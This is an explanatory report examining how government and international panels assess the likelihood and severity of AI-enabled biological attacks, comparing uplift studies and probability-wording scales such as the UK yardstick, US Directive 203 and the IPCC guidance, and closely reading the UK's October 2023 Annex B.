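# How governments and international panels judge the likelihood of AI-enabled biological attacks

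## What official assessments of AI and biological weapons judge

Biological weapons are germs or toxins used deliberately to cause disease or death. Since late 2023, governments and international expert panels have published assessments of whether artificial intelligence makes such weapons easier to develop or use. They worry about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain laboratory science to anyone who asks, and about specialised programs that biologists use to design proteins and other molecules. The assessments come from intelligence analysts, scientists, testing institutes and regulators, who work from different evidence and often answer different questions.

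The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim edition published in May 2024, stated that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". Seventy-five experts contributed to it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second full edition, published in February 2026 under the series' current title, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), stated that major developers had put stronger safeguards on some new models after the developers were "unable to exclude the possibility" that these models could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

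Neither sentence gives a probability of attack, so they don't show that an official estimate went from low to high in under two years, even if they seem to when read together. In 2024 Bengio was describing the state of the evidence. There were few studies, and they did not clearly show that AI helped a malicious person obtain a pathogen better than the internet did. The same sentence adds that future threats are hard to rule out. The 2026 sentence describes what some companies did and why. A threat that can't be ruled out could have a one in three chance of happening, or one in a hundred thousand.

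Both sentences could be true of the same model at the same time if nobody had shown whether it helps. The change in test results between the two editions matters, but the burden of proof also changed. The 2024 wording requires evidence of a threat, while the developers' decisions in 2025 depended on whether they had evidence of safety.

### Four kinds of judgment

According to Bengio and colleagues, governments started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI's risks. An assessment may judge severity, likelihood, what a model can do, or how much the model helps a person. The last two take up most of the space on biology because researchers can at least partly test them.

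A model's capabilities are the easiest to measure, because researchers can set it questions or tasks and score the answers. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That score is striking, but it doesn't measure what anyone managed to do with the model's advice.

Researchers need to measure uplift, the extra success a person has at a task with an AI system compared with a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. The "clear current threat" sentence is based on evidence about uplift, and the "unable to exclude" sentence is also about uplift.

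Likelihood is how probable an event is within a stated period, and it depends on people as well as software. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", and no test of a model shows how many such actors exist or what they want. Some official bodies express likelihood in words such as "unlikely" and assign each word a range of probability. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, mentions likelihood only to note that researchers debate it.

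Severity is how much harm an event would do if it happened. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes a scenario in which a sophisticated attacker uses AI tools to design an agent far more dangerous than natural pathogens, and its release does as much damage as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". That damage is conditional on the release. A catastrophic scenario can still be extremely improbable, and its severity gives no information about its likelihood.

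People confuse the four quantities because "risk" can refer to any of them. The UK government's glossary defines a risk as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts", which doesn't mention probability. When an official writes that AI "increases the risk", readers may need to ask which of the four the official means.

### Uplift and its baseline

Researchers report uplift as either the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share of people who complete a task with the AI system and *p*₀ is the share who complete it with only the baseline resources. In an invented trial with 40 people in each group, 4 succeed with web search and 8 succeed with AI. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2, so a journalist could truthfully write that AI doubled the success rate, although 80% of the people who had it still failed. With groups this small,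 chance alone could easily produce the gap.

In 2023, studies of AI and biological weapons mostly lacked a baseline for comparison. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, says studies had found that models might give instructions for acquiring biological and chemical materials, but had not controlled for what people could already find with existing tools such as web search. Without that baseline, a model that only repeats a textbook looks as dangerous as one that provides new information.

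Later studies did have a baseline, and their results disagree. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran that study, so it was testing its own product. Studies before Anthropic's had found no effect or small effects, generally not statistically significant. But they had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and they tested models that soon became outdated, so their null results are weak evidence about newer models.

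None of these studies has participants make a weapon. Running such a study, or publishing its results, might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers instead use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals. The experiments can't show how well success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon, so that remains a matter of judgment.

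The baseline also changes over time. The UK government noted in 2023 that AI features were being built into search engines, so a control group with "internet access alone" may get some unintended AI help. If researchers compare each new model with the previous one, each gain can look small even as the total grows. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who the participants were, what they had to do, and what the control group was allowed to use.

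### Tacit knowledge

Much of the argument about uplift is about tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people usually learn by doing, not from text. A beginner can fail even with a complete recipe, because they miss things that an experienced worker would notice and that the recipe's author never thought to write down.

The interim edition was cautious mainly for this reason. Bengio argued that relevant information was already widely available but was not enough by itself, since turning a pathogen into a usable weapon has historically required specialised expertise and hands-on skill. Nobody had yet tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work. The UK government also expected tacit knowledge to remain a barrier, along with acquiring components and manufacturing equipment, but added that such barriers had been falling and that AI could speed up the trend.

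By 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Their evidence includes the virology troubleshooting study. Models that handle images, sound and video can also give tailored advice in real time.

How far this goes is debatable. A troubleshooting exam covers the part of laboratory skill that experts can put into words. A good score shows that this part was less tacit than people had assumed, but not that a novice who reads the right answer can act on it successfully. The same authors report that some experts still see acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as significant obstacles for novices.

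### Two kinds of AI system

General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. The UK government mentions AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, and RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins, as examples. A chatbot might explain to a beginner why an experiment failed, whereas a protein design tool doesn't give explanations like this but may propose a molecule that no biologist has seen.

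The British discussion paper and the international reports are mainly about general-purpose AI and discuss biological tools where the two overlap, so a reassuring finding about chatbots may not cover these tools. Controls on them are also much weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of the top tools. A separate study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

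However, turning a digital design into a working organism is difficult, and AI-generated designs often fail when tested. In the most dramatic result so far, researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria, not humans.

The line between the two kinds is getting harder to draw. Some biological models are now so adaptable that Bengio and colleagues count them as general-purpose. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) can operate specialised tools for a user who types in plain English. The industry's own definition of biological tools, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), is also broad and includes foundation models, specialised analytical tools and components of increasingly automated workflows. It is unclear whether a chat window makes such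 tools much more useful to a novice, and there is little research on the question.

### More people, or worse harm

Bengio described two ways AI could increase the risk, and called both speculative. AI could give more people the information and expertise to cause harm, or it could enable more harmful versions of existing threats and eventually new ones. Chatbots mostly raise the first possibility and biological tools mostly the second, although an agent that runs a design tool raises both.

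If AI widens access, more people could attempt an attack, which affects likelihood. If it raises the ceiling, the worst attack they could carry out becomes more severe, even if the number of capable attackers stays the same. The NTI scenario is about the ceiling. The "unable to exclude" sentence mentions only novices, so it is about access, not what a well-equipped expert could do.

Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate among experts over whether AI mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient or enables people with little prior knowledge. The answer affects what governments should do, because refusals in a consumer chatbot are aimed at beginners and would do much less to stop a trained biologist running an open-source design tool on a private computer.

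### Who is judging, and what they can see

Intelligence assessors have the best view of attackers. For Annex B, the UK government drew on intelligence assessments, which readers can't check, as well as research, expert insight and open sources. The assessors themselves thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress.

Scientific panels work mainly from existing research. The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest base, with over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from 40 scientists and other experts who serve in a personal capacity. Both reports carry disclaimers that they do not represent the views of governments, so "official" refers only to who commissioned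 them. Secrecy limits what the panels can assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and the relevant safety tests remains confidential to prevent misuse.

Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run experiments on the models. Their findings depend on what developers let them do, and in 2024 Bengio warned that companies often gave independent auditors too little access for a rigorous assessment. As a rough rule, the people who test the models are not the ones who know about attackers.

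Where the law allows, regulators can require developers to run tests and hand over documents. By early 2026, only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements. A regulator can set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards, and check whether a model has reached it. It may not need to estimate the probability of an attack to do this.

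AI developers aren't official assessors, but they have records of what people ask their models to do, which official assessors mostly lack. In September 2026 Anthropic published five case studies of users whose work could have supported biological weapons development, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). These cases are evidence of how people use models, which benchmarks don't provide. But they are hard to interpret, because someone developing a vaccine could ask the same questions, and the company can count only the cases it catches.

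### The documents, October 2023 to late 2026

American agencies produced a separate group of assessments, some of them under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The European Union and China have dealt with biological misuse mostly in rules and governance frameworks. The main British and international documents are these:

- **October 2023:** the UK government's Annex B, on generative AI to 2025.
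- **October 2023:** the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI.
- **October 2023:** *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, or Annex A, with five scenarios for 2030.
- **May 2024:** the interim international report by Bengio and his contributors.
- **January 2025:** the first full *International AI Safety Report*.
- **October 2025:** the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on capabilities and risk implications.
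- **November 2025:** the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
- **February 2026:** the second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues.
- **July 2026:** the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, whose panel plans thematic briefs and a further annual report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

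## The scales that turn probabilities into words

When an intelligence analyst calls an attack "unlikely", the word is useful only if readers understand it roughly as the analyst meant it. Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence official, learned in 1951 that readers can badly misunderstand such words.

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, and found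 they had all approved the phrase without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix this with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave up because their evidence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. They started again from the numbers and settled on five terms: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

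Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that artificial definitions give language "a bogus precision", and that many readers would still read loosely however carefully the analysts wrote. Kent admitted they were right about the readers. He stopped trying to get an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading his colleagues one at a time.

### Three modern scales

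Intelligence agencies and scientific panels now use scales much like the one Kent wanted. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and British intelligence analysts now use an updated form of it. The government included this probability yardstick in Annex B of its October 2023 assessment of generative AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for US intelligence agencies, which follow the scale in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

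| Step | UK yardstick (2023) | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| 2 | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| 3 | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| 4 | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
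| 5 | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| 6 | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| 7 | Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale, "unlikely" on the American one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Someone who compares only the wording of a British and an American assessment could easily conclude that they disagree when both give the same probability.

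The IPCC's bands also overlap. Anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", so an author who writes only "unlikely" hasn't ruled out a chance of 0.5%. The British term "realistic possibility" breaks Kent's main rule, which was that "possible" and "possibility" should never take an adjective, because readers would disagree about how strong the adjective made them. Readers with the yardstick can look up the range, but a newspaper reader who sees the phrase on its own can't guess that it means 40–50%.

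The UK government's yardstick has six gaps of five percentage points each, so 30% of the range has no term. An analyst who thinks an event has a 7% chance must call it either a "remote chance" or "highly unlikely". The government doesn't explain the gaps, but they probably exist to keep neighbouring terms apart. On the American scale, which has no such gaps, analysts who estimate 19% and 21% must use different terms even though they nearly agree. The British gaps discourage readers from treating the edges of bands as exact, although two analysts at 7% and 8% might still round in opposite directions. Kent's figures leave a similar gap between 12% and 20%.

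The yardstick has changed slightly since 2023. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) keeps the same seven terms and bands but adds an "approximately equal" sign to most of the band edges. A "remote chance" now runs from above 0% to about 5%, and "almost certain" from about 95% to below 100%, so neither term applies to something impossible or certain. "Realistic possibility" now stops just below 50%, so the British scale, unlike the American one, has no term for an exactly even chance.

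### Likelihood and confidence

An estimate of 4% can come from years of good records or from a guess. All three systems therefore use separate terms for analytic confidence, which is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also write a short statement of what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would reduce that uncertainty. The rating can also indicate how easily new information might overturn the judgment. American analysts base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on their understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence,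 because readers mix the two up.

Here is an invented example. Analysts have to judge whether a particular extremist group will make a biological weapon within a year, and they could write either of these:

- "There is a remote chance that the group will do so. We have high confidence in this judgment, because several independent and recent sources report that the group has neither the means nor the interest."
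- "There is a remote chance that the group will do so. We have low confidence in this judgment, because our only source left the group two years ago."

In the low-confidence case, the analysts might think there is a 10% chance that the group has started a secret programme since their source left. If it has, they give it a 40% chance of succeeding within the year, and if it hasn't, almost none. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, a "remote chance". But one reliable report that the programme exists would raise the estimate to 40%, a "realistic possibility". In the high-confidence case, a single report would probably move the estimate much less. A minister who reads only the likelihood would treat the two groups alike, even though the group with the out-of-date source needs much closer watching.

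Some intelligence specialists would object to the low-confidence version. In a paper with information up to April 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (NIU), which trains American intelligence staff, discuss a hypothetical judgment, held with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. They call this pairing nonsensical. The objection ought to apply here too, because a remote chance that something will happen is the same as near certainty that it won't, and it is hard to see how analysts with such poor evidence can be so sure.

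Analysts can judge that a group is unlikely to attempt a biological attack and still have low confidence in that judgment. Very few groups have ever tried to make a biological weapon, and analysts who know nothing special about a particular group can reasonably start from that record. Their ignorance about the group then lowers their confidence without raising the estimate much. An assessment would be clearer if it explained this, since "low confidence" alone doesn't show which part of the reasoning is weak.

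American analysts have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence separate. NIU found that agencies defined confidence differently, that analysts often used the same factors to judge both, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

The IPCC has stricter rules about when to give a likelihood. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. From these ratings they derive one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". They normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Otherwise they state the confidence level alone or, when the evidence is weakest, only the two ratings, for example "limited evidence, low agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

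Under these rules, a panel probably couldn't give any likelihood for an AI-enabled biological attack, because there are few studies and the experts disagree. It could still state its confidence about how severe an attack would be, because under the IPCC guidance, authors should report their certainty about a cause separately from their certainty about its effects.

Intelligence analysts have less freedom to refuse to estimate a likelihood. Kent complained that they were not allowed to write "It is impossible to estimate", because officials would ask what they were paid for or threaten to take the question to someone less qualified.

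### What readers make of the words

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which followed Kent's article in the CIA's journal, David Wark tested how far the people who write and read intelligence agree on such terms. He surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions, and they marked the chances out of 100 that each one conveyed, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

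Analysts largely agreed on what several of the standard terms meant. For "almost certainly", 99% of them were within ten points of the most common answer, compared with 90% for "probably" and 80% for "unlikely". They agreed much less on "serious possibility". Only 49% were near the most common answer, and there was a significant spread from 25% to 95%. Policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts did, as had happened with the Yugoslavia estimate. Wark ran the survey informally and acknowledged that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within offices could have biased it. His analysts also had no official scale to follow, so the results don't show how well later analysts would do with Directive 203.

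The IPCC gives its readers a table that translates its probability terms into numbers, and psychologists have tested whether it works. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered so that unlikely terms appeared as often as likely ones. For every sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

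Only 4.6% of the people without guidance, and 7.5% of those with the table available, gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell inside the IPCC's official 0–10%. In both groups, about half gave a range wholly above 10%. People also read the other terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, taking high probabilities as lower and low ones as higher. Awkward double negatives in some of the sentences might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

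*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports a later, much larger test of whether printing the percentages helps, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, together with the translation table, while the other saw the range in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the numbers in the sentence, people's readings were closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished the terms better and agreed more with each other. The pattern held across samples and languages.

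Printing the percentages beside the terms helped, but most people still didn't read the terms as the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, reports that 27% of people read them as intended without the percentages and 40% did with them. A co-author of the study attributed the different readings partly to people's own opinions about the climate. It seems plausible that opinions about AI would have a similar effect, although these experiments didn't test it.

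Another remedy is to change the bands to fit the way people already use the words. Budescu and other colleagues based new bands on what American respondents took four terms to mean, then tested them on Australian and British respondents. About 40% of those respondents' interpretations fitted the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The IPCC's band for "very unlikely" was much too narrow and too close to zero to match ordinary usage. The UK government also says it drew on academic research to match its terms to an average reader's understanding. But ordinary speech has few words that reliably mean one in 500, so a scale that follows it closely will tend to have only coarse bands for very low probabilities.

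In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue against using negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities when positive ones such as "a small probability" are available, because negative terms direct attention to the event not happening. Kent had earlier written that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than the analyst intends. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how bad the consequences seem, which could make it hard to describe a small chance of a pandemic clearly.

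### A twentyfold rise within the lowest band

If the chance of a catastrophic attack within a year rose from 0.2% to 4%, the attack would be twenty times as likely but would still be a "remote chance" on the British yardstick.

A rise from 0.2% to 4% makes an attack 20 times more probable but doesn't change the British term for its likelihood, while a rise from 45% to 60% changes the term from "realistic possibility" to "likely", although the event is only a third more probable. This happens because the yardstick separates its terms by percentage points, and the 3.8 points between 0.2% and 4% are less than the width of one of its gaps. This matters little when analysts are judging whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. It matters much more for rare disasters, where the expected harm grows by the same ratio as the probability. If the attack would kill a million people, the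 rise from 0.2% to 4% increases the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) from 2,000 to 40,000.

The difference is more obvious over a longer period. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the yearly probability. For 0.2% this gives about 2%, still a "remote chance". For 4% it gives about 34%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick and two steps higher. A one-year assessment can therefore use the same words for two risks that differ greatly over a decade.

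The other scales work a little better for this example. On the American scale, 4% is "remote", while 0.2% strictly has no term because the lowest band starts at 1%. The IPCC would call 0.2% "exceptionally unlikely" and 4% "very unlikely", so its wording would change. But a twentyfold rise from 0.01% to 0.2% would still be hidden, because both figures fall in the IPCC's lowest band.

The wide band is defensible because analysts usually can't tell 0.2% from 4%. The UK government avoids exact percentages in its assessments because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and separate words for one in 500 and one in 25 could suggest knowledge that nobody has. Kent dropped his 11 phrases for much the same reason. But the width of the band also means that "remote chance" in two successive assessments is very weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown.

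Analysts with evidence of a change can describe it without a new term. ODNI requires them to explain how their major judgments differ from earlier ones, so they could write that the chance remains remote but is many times higher than it was two years ago. The IPCC guidance recommends a numerical range instead of a word whenever there is enough information, and encourages reporting on improbable outcomes with very large effects. The UK's risk registers use a finer scale for rare events.

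### "Could", "may" and "potential"

Many sentences about AI and biological weapons contain no estimative word, only claims that AI "could" help an attacker, "may" lower barriers or has the "potential" to do harm. None of the three scales includes these words, and they would be hard to add because they don't refer to a particular range of probability. "Terrorists could use AI to make a weapon" is true whether the chance is 0.2% or 80%, and it would not be wrong even if no attack ever happened.

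"Could" is also ambiguous. Kent listed it as a synonym for "possible" but noted that analysts also used it for capability, as in a statement that the Soviets could develop a certain radar "though we have no evidence that they are doing so". Similarly, a statement about AI such as "the model could help a novice produce a pathogen" might mean that testers have found the ability, or only that they haven't ruled it out. "Potential" can also describe either what a technology is able to do or what might happen because of it.

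Kent wanted to keep words such as "possible". He thought "possible" was the honest choice when something important was neither certain nor impossible and the evidence didn't support any odds. Officials would then know to make contingency plans, unless analysts had already given them so many trivial possibilities that they had stopped paying attention. The UK government is less tolerant of such words. Its 2025 guidance gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of implying a judgment without making clear what it is. The government's 2023 assessment of generative AI printed the yardstick but relied on "can", "could" and "potential" when it discussed terrorists and weapons.

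Readers may infer a probability from a word even when the writer intends none. In Wark's survey, the most common value for "may", "might" and "could" was 50%, and for "may" 73% of analysts were within ten percentage points of it. Some of that agreement may be an artefact, because Wark recorded the average when someone marked several adjacent values, so a person who thought a word covered everything from 10% to 90% would have counted as a 50%. But fewer than one in five respondents said these words had no numerical meaning. An official who writes that AI "may" enable a biological attack could therefore leave some readers thinking the chances are about even.

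## The UK assessment of October 2023

In the last week of October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI and two annexes. All three mention biological weapons. Annex B includes the probability yardstick but uses none of its terms in the one paragraph that deals directly with biological weapons.

### Who wrote the three papers

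The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". Because of that purpose, the government chose to focus on evidence for risks, while acknowledging that some experts thought some of them overstated. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the paper, according to *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international reports. The government stated that the paper did not represent its policy or the views of the reviewers, who had only provided comments.

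The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote *Future Risks of Frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy". In the acknowledgements, GO-Science thanked academics, staff of AI companies and officials from many parts of government, including GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but added that the paper didn't necessarily reflect their views.

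Annex B has no named author and no statement about whether it is government policy. The UK government states on the discussion paper's web page that "this discussion paper" is not government policy, but it is unclear whether that phrase includes Annex B.

Annex B is the only one of the three papers that draws on intelligence assessments, though the government's publicity could have made this clearer. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, first describes all three papers as drawing on intelligence and only later attributes this to Annex B. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) said the government was publishing "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". This makes Annex B sound like the agencies' own work, although intelligence was only one of its four kinds of source. Unlike the discussion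 paper, which has more than 270 footnotes, Annex B has none, so readers can't tell which of its judgments come from intelligence and which from published research.

### The April 2025 date

The web versions of the discussion paper and Annex B are now marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The UK government's log records only one change on that day, the addition of Annex C, which is a longer account of the scenarios in Annex A. But those scenarios date from the preparations for the 2023 summit, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*. The wording of Annex B is unchanged from the original PDF, the UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*.

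Some people have nevertheless mistaken Annex B for a new report. Pascal calls it the government's "April 2025 report" in *The Safety and Security Risks of Generative AI to 2025*, a newsletter post bylined ChatGPT-4o.

The mistake matters because Annex B is a forecast. It refers to "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 means until about April 2025, the same month as the update. Someone who takes the update for the publication date would extend the forecast to October 2026 and apply it to models that did not exist when it was written. The 18-month period also clarifies the phrase "to 2025", which could otherwise mean the start or the end of that year.

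### The paragraph on weapons

The assessors listed six "most significant risks that could manifest by 2025". The last is "weapon instruction", and it takes up three sentences.

In the first statement, the UK government says that violent non-state actors can use generative AI to "assemble knowledge" about physical attacks. The statement covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons together, although they require very different materials and skills. It is a modest claim about what models could already do in 2023, because people can also assemble knowledge with a search engine or in a library. The assessors didn't compare AI with these other methods, so they didn't establish whether it works better.

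In the second sentence, the assessors wrote that the leading companies were building safeguards, with varying effectiveness. In the third, they wrote that tacit knowledge and other barriers "will persist", although AI "could" make them fall faster. Neither phrase is an estimative term, and the assessors gave no evidence that the barriers were falling and no indication of how fast.

None of this is an estimate of likelihood. Elsewhere in the same list, the assessors did give one, judging it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. They didn't explain why they gave none for weapons. Perhaps they had too little evidence, or had a firmer judgment that they couldn't publish.

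### The judgments that do use the yardstick

Three judgments elsewhere in Annex B have a bearing on biology and do use the yardstick.

The assessment says that generative AI has "the potential" to enhance terrorists' capabilities in areas including propaganda, weapons development and attack planning. It then makes its most reassuring judgement, that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. But an impediment might stop an attacker completely or only cause a month's delay, so this judgement does not mean that every attacker would almost certainly fail.

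The most worrying judgment is about unskilled attackers. The body of Annex B says generative AI will almost certainly "continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated people seeking to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. The summary says it will almost certainly "enable" them to carry out such attacks. This is a much stronger claim, because the lowered barriers could still be too high for them. Neither version is specifically about biology. Even the stronger one would be true if a few novice hackers managed their first serious cyber-attack while supply chains remained an obstacle to biological attacks.

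The discussion paper's introduction to misuse repeats the milder version just after a sentence saying that frontier AI "may" help bad actors design biological and chemical weapons, among other things. A reader could easily conclude that the government was almost certain about weapons too, when the near certainty applied to barriers in general.

Biotechnology itself comes up only in the conclusions. The assessors saw a "realistic possibility", or 40–50% on the yardstick, that by 2025 generative AI would accelerate "some of the technologies it converges with". Their four examples were quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnologies, so the judgment could turn out right even if AI sped up quantum computing and did nothing for biology. They added that any resulting increase in risk would "likely be felt beyond 2025", which suggests that they saw AI-driven biotechnology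 mainly as a later problem. They didn't estimate how long after 2025 the increase would be felt, or how large it would be.

### How Annex B ranks severity

The assessors sorted risks into three overlapping groups. They judged digital risks, such as cyber-attacks and fraud, to be the most likely and to have the highest impact up to 2025. They expected risks to political systems and societies to become just as significant, and said physical risks would "likely rise".

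A biological attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. It would be physical, but the assessors expected physical risks to rise because companies and governments would build AI into infrastructure and buildings, where it might fail or give attackers a way in. That reasoning doesn't cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice, so "physical risks will likely rise" can't be read as a judgment that biological attacks were becoming more likely.

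It is also unclear what "highest impact" means. If it means the harm an event would do if it happened, ranking fraud above a biological attack that might kill thousands of people seems odd. The ranking makes more sense if the assessors meant the total harm they expected by 2025, which also depends on likelihood. If a biological attack would kill 100,000 people but had a one in 100,000 chance of happening in that period, the expected number of deaths would be one, while fraud was certain to harm a great many people. On this reading, biological attacks could rank low purely because they were unlikely, even though one might do more harm than anything else on the list if it happened.

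The assessment also excludes military uses of generative AI, and its paragraph on weapons covers only non-state attackers. This leaves out governments with secret biological weapons programmes. Such governments would probably already have laboratories, trained staff and ways of obtaining materials, so the obstacles in Annex B would matter much less to them.

### The discussion paper's "still limited" impact

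The UK government wrote in its discussion paper, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks", that models in 2023 had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Models connected to laboratory robots or cloud labs (automated laboratories that customers use remotely) could instruct the equipment directly. Specialised biological tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions.

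Even so, the government said the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited". Significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work, although advances in AI and laboratory automation could soon reduce some of them. Experts disagreed about how large the risk would be.

"Still limited" describes AI's effect up to then, not the probability of an attack. It was presumably a judgment based on the remaining barriers. It can't have been a measurement, because the studies of the time had no web-search baseline. The government put this caveat in a passage about future models, but it applies equally to the models that researchers had already tested. The judgment was reasonable, but a careful study could have overturned it in either direction.

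The discussion paper also makes the supply-chain impediment in Annex B less reassuring. The government wrote that current AI posed risks particularly where biological and chemical supply chains "already feature vulnerabilities". The impediment therefore depends on how well suppliers check their customers, which the assessors didn't examine.

### The bioweapons scenario in Annex A

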